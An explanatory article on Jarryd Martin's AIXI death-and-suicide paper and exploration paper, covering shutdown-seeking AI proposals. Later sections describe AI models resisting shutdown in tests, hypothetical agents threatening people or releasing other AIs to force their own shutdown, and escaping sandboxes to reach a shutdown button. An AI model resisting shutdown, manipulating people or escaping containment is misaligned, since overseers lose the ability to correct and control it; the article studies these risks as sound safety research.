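# Jarryd Martin: research in Marcus Hutter's universal AI group at the Australian National University

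## Who is Jarryd Martin, and what does the public record show?

Jarryd Martin is an artificial intelligence researcher who wrote two papers, both as first author, in the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) defined death for idealised intelligent agents, which no computer could run, and proved theorems about when they avoid or seek it. In *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, Martin, Sasikumar and colleagues (2017) presented a working algorithm that lets a learning agent explore unfamiliar situations with little computation, and reported its scores on video games.

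### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses an action at each time step, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each possible history. In the 2016 paper, the agent is only its policy. It has no body that could stop working, so "death" needs a definition before anyone can prove anything about it.

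Designers express what they want through the reward. Sasikumar's master's thesis, *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which came from the same project as Martin's second paper, gives the example of a car racing game. The agent receives a negative reward at every time step, so it does best by reaching the finish line quickly.

To compare policies, researchers compute their value, the expected discounted future reward of following them. Discounting means that later rewards count for less. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. For a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h_{<t}$, the value is

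$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{\gamma_t\,\mathbb{E}[r_t] + \gamma_{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}] + \gamma_{t+2}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+2}] + \cdots}{\Gamma_t}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma_t$ is the discount for that step. The expected reward $\mathbb{E}[r_t]$ is the average of the possible rewards at that step, weighted by their probabilities under $\nu$ when the policy picks the actions. The formula multiplies each step's expected reward by its discount and adds the results. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the sum of the discounts still to come, puts the total on the same scale as a single reward.

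An agent that starts out ignorant of its environment also has to decide how much to explore. It can collect reward in ways it already knows, or try something new that may turn out better. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, gives two reasons why this is hard. Exploration gives up immediate rewards, and it may lead the agent into traps from which it cannot recover. Martin's first paper is about the worst of those traps, and the second is about not wasting exploration on what the agent has, in effect, already seen.

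The papers also differ in what they assume about the environment. Most reinforcement learning research assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Sasikumar lists two further assumptions of the classical theory. The first is that the agent observes the state fully. The second is that the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that the agent can always get back to where it was, so it cannot die. General reinforcement learning, the speciality of Hutter's group, drops all three assumptions, as the 2016 paper requires. The 2017 paper returns to Markov decision processes, the setting for most practical algorithms.

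### AIXI and its relatives

Marcus Hutter describes universal artificial intelligence on his website, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, as a "mathematical top-down approach to AI". Top-down means defining a perfect agent first, then asking how a real computer could approximate it. In his lecture slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he describes the approach as decision theory plus universal induction, and breaks universal induction down into "Ockham + Bayes + Turing". The agent treats computer programs as possible descriptions of its world (Turing), gives simpler programs more credence at the outset (Ockham), and adjusts that credence as evidence comes in (Bayes). It then takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

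The 2016 paper studies three agents of this kind. AIμ already knows the true environment, μ. It has nothing to learn and simply follows the policy with the highest value. AIξ does not know the true environment. It has a class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible ones, and it predicts the next percept by averaging over them:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu(h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t), \qquad w_\nu(h_{1:t}) = w_\nu(h_{<t})\times\frac{\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

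In the first formula, each environment $\nu$'s probability for the percept $e_t$ counts in proportion to the environment's current weight. The second formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the new weight once the history $h_{1:t}$ includes step $t$. The weight starts from a prior $w_\nu$, which is above zero for every environment in the class, and rises whenever $\nu$ assigned the latest percept a higher probability than the mixture did.

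Suppose, for example, that the class holds two environments with equal starting weight. A certain action yields a reward nine times in ten in the first environment and half the time in the second, so the agent initially estimates the chance of a reward at 70%. If the action then yields a reward, the weight of the first environment rises from 50% to about 64%, and the estimate for the next try rises to about 76%.

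AIXI is the special case of AIξ with the largest class of environments and a fixed rule for the priors. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The prior weight of an environment is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits long has a prior weight of 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight. The class includes semimeasures, which are probability assignments whose total may be less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

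No computer can run AIXI. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), by Joel Veness, Hutter and three others, states that AIXI is "by no means an algorithmic solution" to the general problem. Leike proved that even a computation that can revise its answer indefinitely cannot in general settle on AIXI's policy, though it can settle on a policy whose value is within any chosen margin of AIXI's.

Researchers have also disputed how good an ideal AIXI is, and much of the criticism has come from Hutter's own group. Hutter had proved AIXI optimal in several senses, including Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so it isn't evidence in AIXI's favour. Leike also showed that an unlucky choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically.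 In *AIXIJS*, an ANU master's thesis that put AIXI variants into a web demo, Aslanides (2016) mentions another known flaw, which is that AIXI explores too little to be sure of finding the best policy even in the long run. Martin's first paper came out of Hutter's group while it was investigating AIXI's flaws.

Martin and colleagues justify studying an agent that nobody can build partly on safety grounds. Nobody has the full specification of a generally intelligent machine, and some researchers argue that methods of control should come before the machine. Until such a machine exists, general theory is one of the few ways to reason about how it would behave.

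### The two papers and who worked on them

The 2016 paper exists in two versions. The longer is an ANU technical report dated 3 June 2016. Martin and his two co-authors wrote the shorter one for AGI-16, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, and Springer published it on pages 23 to 32 of the proceedings. They thank John Aslanides and Jan Leike for reading drafts but do not describe their own individual contributions.

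The 2017 paper appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a large general conference that met in Melbourne from 19 to 25 August that year. It is on pages 2471 to 2478 of the proceedings. Australian Research Council grant DP150104590 partly supported the work, according to a footnote.

Suraj Narayanan Sasikumar's thesis covers the same work as this second paper and records who did what. Sasikumar dates the work from July 2016 to May 2017, so it began within weeks of the technical report on death, but does not say whether Martin was involved from the first month. The thesis opens with a declaration that Sasikumar designed the algorithm in collaboration with Martin, and that the implementation and the infrastructure for testing it were "entirely my own original work". Martin's documented contribution is therefore to the algorithm's design, since Sasikumar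 wrote the code behind the published scores.

It is harder to tell who wrote the prose. The thesis and the conference paper share whole passages nearly word for word, including the summary of what is new in the method. Martin's position as first author suggests a leading role but does not show which passages Martin drafted.

In the acknowledgements, Sasikumar calls Martin "my collaborator in this Project", recalls days of toil "over broken theories and random agents", and thanks Tom Everitt for supervising the thesis. Everitt, an ANU student at the time, coauthored both of Martin's papers. A Lifeboat Foundation biography gives Everitt's speciality as AI safety and includes the 2016 paper among Everitt's works.

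Other documents place Martin among the group's students. In November 2016, Leike listed Martin among "my fellow students", along with Everitt, Aslanides and Sultan Javed. A month earlier, Aslanides thanked "Jarryd" as a friend and lab partner and called the group the Intelligent Agents research group. Sasikumar's list of lab mates adds Elliot Catt and again includes Sultan Javed. This is presumably the Sultan Javed Majeed named as Hutter's tutor on the course page for the Australian National University's *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence COMP4620/COMP8620* (2017).

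### After 2017

Martin's fullest self-description is a profile on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the name jarrydmartinx. In March 2026 it read "AI/ML research scientist", with a focus on reinforcement learning, "mostly on AI Safety and exploration Methods for Deep RL". This fits the two papers well, except that the 2017 algorithm uses linear function approximation, which estimates value as a weighted sum of features (measured properties of a state). Deep reinforcement learning is more complex and estimates value with many-layered neural networks. No later research by Martin on exploration with deep networks has surfaced in print.

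The profile lists ANU as the affiliation and Melbourne as the location. ANU is in Canberra and the profile is undated, so the affiliation could as easily be past as current.

It also displays four collections of code. Three implement standard methods: deep reinforcement learning algorithms, generative models of images, and supervised learning, mostly with neural networks for classification. They look like the work of someone learning the field by reimplementing its methods. The fourth is directly tied to Hutter's programme. It implements MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues presented in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011) as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI.

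MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the two parts of AIXI that no computer can carry out. It uses context tree weighting instead of the mixture over all programs. This is an efficient average over many small models that predict the next bit of experience from the last few bits. It uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of a search through every possible future. This samples futures from the learned model, mostly for the actions that look promising. Hutter's slides list noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and poker among the games that a single agent of this type learned from scratch. Martin's version shows a practical interest in AIXI alongside the theorems of 2016, but it isn't evidence of new research results.

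The public record contains little else about Martin. The profile links to a personal website, and the blogging platform Ghost has a directory entry under Martin's name, labelled "Reinforcement Learning, Artificial Intelligence Safety", with no posts or dates. Some of the people around Martin went on to the AI company DeepMind, Aslanides in 2017 and Hutter in 2019, but no public source shows that Martin worked there. No document specifies the degree Martin was studying for at ANU, and no thesis, recorded talk, dated later post or statement of pronouns has been found.

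Martin may have written other papers, though probably not with Hutter at the main machine learning conferences. ML Anthology, which indexes those conferences and some journals, listed 87 publications by Hutter in July 2026, and only the IJCAI paper also listed Martin. The index leaves out the 2016 paper, so it would miss other work at smaller venues too.

Other researchers have cited the 2017 exploration paper much more than the 2016 paper on death. ANU's research portal, which credits the exploration paper to Martin, Narayanan (Sasikumar) and colleagues, showed 54 citations in the Scopus database in April 2026. Crossref, a registry that publishers use to link references between papers, showed 6 for the paper on death in May 2026. The two databases count citations differently, and Crossref's number is for the Springer version, so it may miss papers that cite only the technical report.

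## How did the 2016 paper define an agent's death, and when would an agent seek it?

Martin and colleagues define an agent's death as the end of its interaction with the environment, and they interpret the probability missing from a semimeasure as the chance of death. Under this interpretation, AIμ, which knows its environment, avoids certain death when rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had written in 2011 about mortality in AIXI-like agents that can modify their own code, but Martin and colleagues do not cite them.

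### Why AIXI's predictions fall short of 1

Under an ordinary probability measure, the chances of all the ways a string can continue add up to the chance of the string itself. A semimeasure $\nu$ only has to meet a weaker condition:

$$\nu(\epsilon) \le 1, \qquad \nu(x) \ge \sum_{y} \nu(xy)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the empty string, $x$ is any string, and $y$ runs over the possible next symbols. The probabilities of the strings that extend $x$ by one symbol may add up to less than the probability of $x$.

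AIXI has to accept such hypotheses because of the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no general procedure can tell whether a program will finish. One of the programs in AIXI's mixture might print forty percepts and then compute forever without printing the next. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no algorithm can pick out the programs that define proper probability measures, so the mixture keeps the others too. The programs that get stuck make the mixture's probabilities for the next percept sum to less than one.

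The size of the gap at one step is the measure loss:

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

If a hypothesis gives probability 0.5 to a percept with a reward and 0.3 to one without, and allows no other percepts, the measure loss is 0.2.

Martin and colleagues interpret this 0.2 as the probability of death because a policy can only act on a history that ends in a percept, so an agent that receives no percept never acts again. The definition is very general, since any sequence of death probabilities can be represented by some semimeasure.

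### Death as a state with reward 0

The paper's second definition of death is a death-state, in which the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. The reward in that percept determines how good or bad dying is for the agent, while the observation makes no difference.

To connect the two definitions, the authors construct a second environment, $\mu'$, from any environment $\mu$. Every ordinary percept keeps its probability, and a new death-percept with reward 0 gets the missing probability. Once the death-percept appears, it repeats forever. In the example above, the three probabilities are now 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.

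By Theorem 5, every policy has the same value in $\mu$ and $\mu'$. This is because the steps at which the agent is still alive have the same probabilities in both environments, so they add the same amount to both values. Steps in the death-state occur only in $\mu'$, and each adds a reward of 0.

The equality is easy to get because the construction sets the death reward at 0, but it shows that a designer who models the world with semimeasures has implicitly given death that reward. The authors also conclude that an agent can reason effectively about its death without representing it explicitly, let alone in a way its designers could recognise.

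### When AIμ avoids death and when it seeks it

Suppose an action leads to certain death, so that its measure loss is 1. No percept can follow, so the action's value is 0. Whether 0 is a good outcome depends on the values of the other available actions.

Theorem 7 covers bounded rewards that are never negative. The authors assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. Since no reward is negative, that value must be positive. It is therefore higher than the fatal action's value of 0, so AIμ does not take the fatal action. Without the assumption, every action could have a value of 0, and the agent would have no reason to prefer living. The authors exclude such cases because, they say, the agent then has nothing interesting to decide.

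Theorem 8 covers bounded rewards that are all negative. Any action that leaves some chance of survival then has a negative value, while death has a value of 0, so AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available. The car in Sasikumar's racing game hurries to the finish line for the same reason, since the negative rewards stop there. Martin and colleagues also describe the death-seeking case as a reward range from -1 to 0, which is slightly too broad because an agent that could collect 0 forever would be indifferent between that and death.

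Both theorems concern certain death, but shifting the rewards can also change whether an agent risks death. Suppose AIμ chooses once between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever. The risky action kills the agent immediately with probability 0.5, and otherwise gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Death has a value of 0, so the risky action is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The safe action is worth 0.6, so the agent chooses it. If every reward is reduced by 1, the safe action is worth -0.4. The risky action then leads either to rewards of 0 or to death, which is still worth 0, so its value is 0 and the agent chooses it.

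In standard reinforcement learning this cannot happen, because subtracting a constant lowers the value of every policy equally. With measure loss, the agent loses the constant only while it is alive. If $c$ is the constant and $S$ is the discounted share of the future that the agent can expect to live through, then

$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} - c\,S$$

For the safe action $S$ is 1, and for the gamble it is 0.5. The two actions have equal value at $c = 0.2$. If the designer subtracts 0.3, the safe action is worth 0.3 and the gamble 0.35. The agent then risks its life even though every reward it can receive is still positive. Theorem 7 rules out only certain death, so it does not exclude this. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number has no such effect, because death stays at 0.

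The reversal disappears if the death reward shifts with the others. At a death reward of -1, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (-1) = -0.5, which is less than -0.4, so the agent chooses the safe option again. Martin and colleagues also attribute the reversal to death's fixed reward, which stays at 0 while the other rewards shift unless a designer adds an explicit death-state and sets its reward. In this sense, they write, the reward range determines how strongly the agent is driven to preserve itself.

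### Death or ignorance?

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has much to do with death. They call death the mainstream interpretation, but know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. A program that gets stuck has stopped making predictions, which may be a defect in the hypothesis rather than a forecast. Hutter co-authored both the death interpretation and the main alternative to it.

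Their alternative is to treat the gap as total ignorance. If 0.2 of the probability is missing, it could belong to any continuation. The agent's belief is a set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the 0.2. They use the Choquet integral, a tool for calculating with imprecise probabilities, to get a single value from this set. Here it equals the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set gives. In effect, the agent assumes the missing probability falls on the worst possible future.

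This often changes nothing. If no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst future is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth exactly as much as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are then equal.

The death and ignorance readings differ when the lowest reward is something other than 0. In an environment that the authors call "perilous", action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives it. Each step's reward is weighted half as much as the previous step's. Under the death reading, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent avoids action 2. Under the ignorance reading, the worst that can happen instead of the ending is a reward of 1 forever. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3, so the agent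 chooses it.

With negative rewards, the change goes the other way. The table shows the gamble from the last section under three readings, assuming the lowest possible reward is 0 before the subtraction and -1 after it. The third reading, Solomonoff normalisation, scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe action | Gamble | Safe action, minus 1 | Gamble, minus 1 |
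|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | -0.4 | 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.6 | 0.5 | -0.4 | -0.5 |
| Normalisation | 0.6 | 1 | -0.4 | 0 |

The agent changes its choice only when measure loss is interpreted as death. An agent that instead assumes the worst never values guaranteed measure loss above staying alive, whatever the sign of the rewards, so it doesn't have the preference for death in Theorem 8.

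Wyeth and Hutter also found a computational advantage. For a broad class of non-negative utilities, an algorithm can approximate their value ever more closely from below. Under the death interpretation, this is generally impossible if rewards can be negative. However, they call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

Theorems 7 and 8 still hold for AIμ despite this challenge. AIμ knows its environment, so if that environment stops sending percepts, the measure loss isn't due to ignorance. AIXI's measure loss, however, combines worlds that end with programs that merely got stuck, and whether AIXI would seek death depends on how its designer chose to value the missing measure. Any practical use of the result would involve an agent that has to learn, so this is a real weakness in the safety proposal that the authors based on it.

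### A proposal for agents that end themselves

That proposal addresses the shutdown problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines this as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. The problem arises because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running.

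Martin and colleagues suggested giving an agent negative rewards so that it would seek its own death instead of trying to preserve itself. While it was too weak to end its own existence, it would do its task, because good work makes the rewards less negative. Once it was capable enough, it would destroy itself instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Unlike the tripwires that some safety researchers had proposed, this approach would not need designers to state a condition whose violation shuts the system down. A sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way round any such condition.

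The authors call the idea tentative. They warn that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk in itself, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. They also warn that real machines may behave differently, because the agents in the paper are incomputable.

Hutter was still presenting the idea in 2024. He lists a keynote from that year, "ASI Safety via AIXI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), at the Australian AI Safety Forum, which was held at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 November, according to Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024*. In a condensed transcript, posted in the forum thread *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he describes an agent with negative rewards that performs well while it is below human level but prefers to stop once it is superhuman. He again counts the absence of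 an explicit tripwire as an advantage. He presented this proposal near the end of the talk, after others such as short-sighted agents and agents that leave risky decisions to a mentor.

### What later work made of it

Two philosophers, Goldstein and Robinson (2024), developed the idea most fully in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, placed in environments designed to stop them from shutting themselves down. If designers fear that an AI will learn to hack, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and offer access in exchange for useful work. The AI will do the work if it cannot hack, but if it learns to, it will open the safe and switch itself off.

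They cite Martin and colleagues for a possible fix to this scheme. An AI that learns to press a shutdown button may come to care about the button itself, and disable it so that pressing it no longer shuts the AI down. Systematically negative rewards might instill the goal of shutting down more deeply.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, cites both papers and works out what the idea would need. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability provides a way out, and the shutdown button lies just outside it. The outer one is as strong as possible. Conitzer argues that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI under four assumptions:

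- For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong" and doubts in particular that developers would stop, since they might keep strengthening the inner sandbox to get more work out of the system.

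These details count against the claim that the 2016 proposal needs no explicit condition. In both later versions, designers must decide which abilities are dangerous and make each of them a route to the button. The condition is now in the agent's surroundings instead of its instructions, and designers can still get it wrong. But the approach still has the advantage, as Conitzer notes, that the AI itself wants the tripwire to work, so it has no motive to evade it.

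The best-known objection is that such an agent would try to manipulate people into shutting it down, as Nate Soares and colleagues warned in 2015. A commenter on the 2023 online draft, *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, argued that the risk of being switched off deters an AI from threatening to blow up a building unless it gets money, but would not deter an AI that wants to be off. The commenter also saw no reason for such an AI to stop at threats, because real harm makes shutdown more likely. Another participant replied that people should commit to switching it off at the first plausible threat, and would lose only its services by doing so.

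Goldstein and Robinson answer that such failures are safe, because the AI ends up switched off and its designers can try again with better surroundings. They also suggest shutting down misbehaving AIs slowly, first removing most of their computing power, so that honest work becomes the quicker route to shutdown. This is convincing for their own example, an AI that produces disturbing pictures to annoy its users, but much less convincing for an AI that can do serious damage before anyone reacts.

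Death is permanent under the 2016 definition, so a machine that people can restart hasn't died. With negative rewards, a restart means further losses, so the agent would have reason to make sure that nobody could ever restart it. Goldstein and Robinson concede that an AI that counted all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to shut itself down completely. Conitzer worries that before shutting down, an AI might release other powerful AIs to make sure that its shutdown worked. Martin and colleagues asked for a safe means of self-destruction, but there still isn't one.

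It is also unclear whether negative rewards would give a real system the intended goal. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but a neural network trained on rewards may learn to pursue something else. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* discusses this worry at length, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way it could happen. If an agent whose purpose is to shut down comes to find the steps towards shutdown rewarding in themselves, it may keep running to collect more of that reward.

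Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, considers shutdown-seeking agents "unlikely to be of much use", but refers readers to Martin and colleagues for another view. Thornley would instead train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives, so that they neither resist shutdown nor seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such neutral agents give up a lot. In a simple game where pressing a button prolongs play and makes more coins available, a neutral agent chooses the longer game only half the time, however many coins it loses by doing so.

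Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as serious as these remedies imply. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading AI models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A request to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind made the instructions clearer still, resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. If clear instructions are enough, designers have little reason to build an agent that seeks its own death. But shutdown in Schlatter's tests would only have left mathematics problems unfinished, and the 2016 proposal was meant for agents approaching superintelligence.

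## Why does AIXI grow confident that it will survive?

AIXI grows confident that it will survive because only its own death could show that its environment is more dangerous than it seems, and it cannot learn from dying. AIμ knows the true chance of dying at each step, while AIXI and other AIξ agents estimate it as the measure loss of the mixture ξ. In their 2016 paper, Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate tends to zero as it goes on living, even if the danger is real.

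### Safe and risky environments

The paper calls an environment safe if its measure loss is zero after every possible history and action, and risky otherwise. Even in a safe environment, AIXI initially estimates some chance of death, because some of the programs in its mixture get stuck. By Theorem 9, if the true environment is safe and computable, this estimate tends to zero with probability 1, whatever the agent does. This is because the mixture's predictions converge to those of the true environment, whose probabilities for the next percept always add up to 1.

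In a risky environment, the agent's estimate of its risk of death need not converge to the true risk. To show this, Martin and his co-authors compare the true environment $\mu$ with its normalised version, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. Solomonoff normalisation leaves no probability missing, so $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. They assume that the agent's class of environments also contains $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which is not very restrictive for AIXI.

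When the agent survives a step, Bayes' rule changes the relative weight of the two environments as follows:

$$\frac{w_\mu(h_{1:t})}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h_{1:t})} = \frac{w_\mu(h_{<t})}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}(h_{<t})}\times\bigl(1-L_\mu(h_{<t}a_t)\bigr)$$

The last factor is the true chance of surviving the step, which is never above 1. Theorem 10 therefore states that the agent's belief in the true environment never rises relative to its belief in that environment's safe twin, and falls whenever the agent survives a real risk.

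Which percept the agent receives makes no difference. Even a report that identical machines nearby have just died would not favour $\mu$, because the twin produces such reports in the same proportions. Only the agent's own death would favour $\mu$. Martin and colleagues, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call this an observation selection effect because the agent observes only histories in which it is still alive.

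The paper's abstract says that the agent's belief in its survival increases over time, which goes a little further than Theorem 10. The theorem compares one environment with its own twin, but AIXI's mixture contains many others. A fire alarm, for example, could raise the estimated chance of death for a while by making dangerous environments more probable relative to unrelated safe ones.

### An example with two hypotheses

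This example uses a small AIξ, whose beliefs are easy to calculate, instead of AIXI. The agent has only two hypotheses and gives them equal prior weight. They are identical except that the agent has a 10% chance of dying at every step under one and no chance of dying under the other. In this example, the risky hypothesis is true.

| Steps survived | Weight of the risky hypothesis | Estimated chance of death at the next step | True chance of surviving this long |
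|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The true risk at the next step is 10% in every row.

The agent's reasoning is sound. If a thousand such agents start in the safe world and a thousand in the risky one, all of the first thousand are alive after 50 steps, along with about five of the others. A survivor that is nearly certain of being in the safe world is therefore usually right. The survivors in the risky world have no way to find out that they are wrong.

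Their confidence can also change what they do. Suppose that staying outside gives a reward of 1 per step, a perfectly safe shelter gives 0.9, and each step's reward counts 90% as much as the previous step's. If the risk is real, staying outside is worth only about 0.47, so AIμ enters the shelter. The learning agent also enters if offered the shelter at the start, when it values staying outside at about 0.74. But if the shelter first becomes available after the agent has survived 14 steps, it values staying outside at just over 0.9 and stays there. Martin and colleagues conclude more generally that the more risk AIXI survives, the more its behaviour diverges from AIμ's.

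### Theorem 11 and its proof

Theorem 11 extends this to AIXI's full mixture. If the true environment is computable and risky, AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero with probability 1 for any sequence of actions. The proof adds up the squared differences between the twin's predictions and the mixture's over all time steps, and shows that the expected total is finite:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Bigl[\bigl(\mu_{\text{norm}}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)-\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\bigr)^2\Bigr]\le K(\mu_{\text{norm}})\ln 2$$

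The proof first replaces the average over $\mu$ with an average over $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. This cannot make the total smaller, because the twin gives every history at least as much probability as $\mu$. The proof then applies a bound from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction that holds for any computable probability measure. If the twin's shortest description is 100 bits long, for example, the total is at most about 69. Because the infinitely many terms are non-negative and have a finite total, they must shrink to zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to the twin's. The twin's predictions add up to 1, which leaves no probability for death.

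A footnote restricts the theorem to AIXI because the proof relies on AIXI's prior of $2^{-K}$. This prior appears in the bound as $K \ln 2$, the natural logarithm of $1/2^{-K}$. Other AIξ agents should have a similar bound if they give the safe twin any positive weight, and the agent with two hypotheses does converge in this way.

How quickly AIXI grows confident depends on the prior. Suppose the safe twin's shortest program is 20 bits longer than the true environment's. The twin then starts with about a millionth of the true environment's weight. If each step carries a 10% risk of death, AIXI must survive about 132 steps before the two weights are equal, and the chance of surviving that long is also about one in a million. So AIXI can become badly overconfident, but only after a run of survival about as improbable as the safe twin seemed at the start.

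### What does "with probability 1" mean here?

Theorem 11 is about a limit that only an agent that lives forever can reach. If the risk of death is a constant 10% per step, the probability of living forever is zero.

Wyeth and Hutter later provided a way to make this precise by proving that every semimeasure of this kind corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite histories together, in which the finite histories receive the missing probability. If the risk of death is a constant 10% at each step, the finite histories have all the probability, so the cases in which Theorem 11 holds and the exceptions to it both have probability zero.

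An agent can have a nonzero chance of living forever if its risk of death shrinks fast enough. If the risk is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the agent lives forever with probability 1/2. But in that case the true risk also tends to zero, so AIXI's estimate is correct in the limit. This holds in general, because infinite histories in which the true risk does not tend to zero have a total probability of zero. Read literally, the theorem therefore doesn't cover the case that makes it interesting, in which the danger persists and AIXI stops expecting it.

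The theorem is better read as conditional on survival, because the proof switches to averaging over $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which describes an agent that survives every step. For that agent, the convergence does hold with probability 1. Averaging this way is the same as looking only at the survivors when the risk of death is constant, but the two can differ when the risk varies with the agent's history, because survivors are more likely to have had safer histories.

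The result also looks less strange if the missing probability only reflects programs that get stuck, because Theorem 11 then describes AIXI discarding those programs. A program that predicts no further percept loses all its weight as soon as another percept arrives. Wyeth and Hutter do not dispute the theorems themselves.

### Living forever without being immortal

Martin and colleagues end their analysis with an agent beside a cliff that can either walk, which is always safe, or jump, which is always fatal. With the usual non-negative rewards, AIXI never jumps. Walking carries no risk, so the factor in Theorem 10 is exactly 1 at each step, and the relative weights of the true environment and a safe version of it do not change. AIXI becomes certain that it will live forever given how it acts, but it may still believe that a jump would kill it. They write that AIXI becomes sure it is immortal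 only by taking risky actions and surviving.

Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis from Hutter's group, summarises the finding as a general rule that AIXI will not take an action that would test whether it is immortal. The cliff example does not support a rule this general, because an agent that maximises expected reward will accept a small risk for a large reward, and in some environments every available action is dangerous. Catt's summary is in a chapter adapted from a draft of the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024).

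### Too little exploration, or too much

Never jumping is sensible if the jump is fatal, but the agent might be wrong about that. Suppose walking gives 0.8 per step and the agent thinks it equally likely that a jump kills it or leads to a reward of 1 per step forever. Jumping is worth an expected 0.5 per step, so the agent walks. It learns nothing about jumping by walking, so its beliefs about the jump never change and it never jumps. If the jump is in fact harmless, the agent loses 0.2 per step forever.

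For similar reasons, AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current position tends to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time tends to zero with probability 1. Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI can fall short of the optimum in his 2010 paper *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter attribute the failure to too little exploration and survey several remedies. One is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability given by the hypothesis's current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Another is BayesExp, which explores in bursts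 whenever it expects to learn enough.

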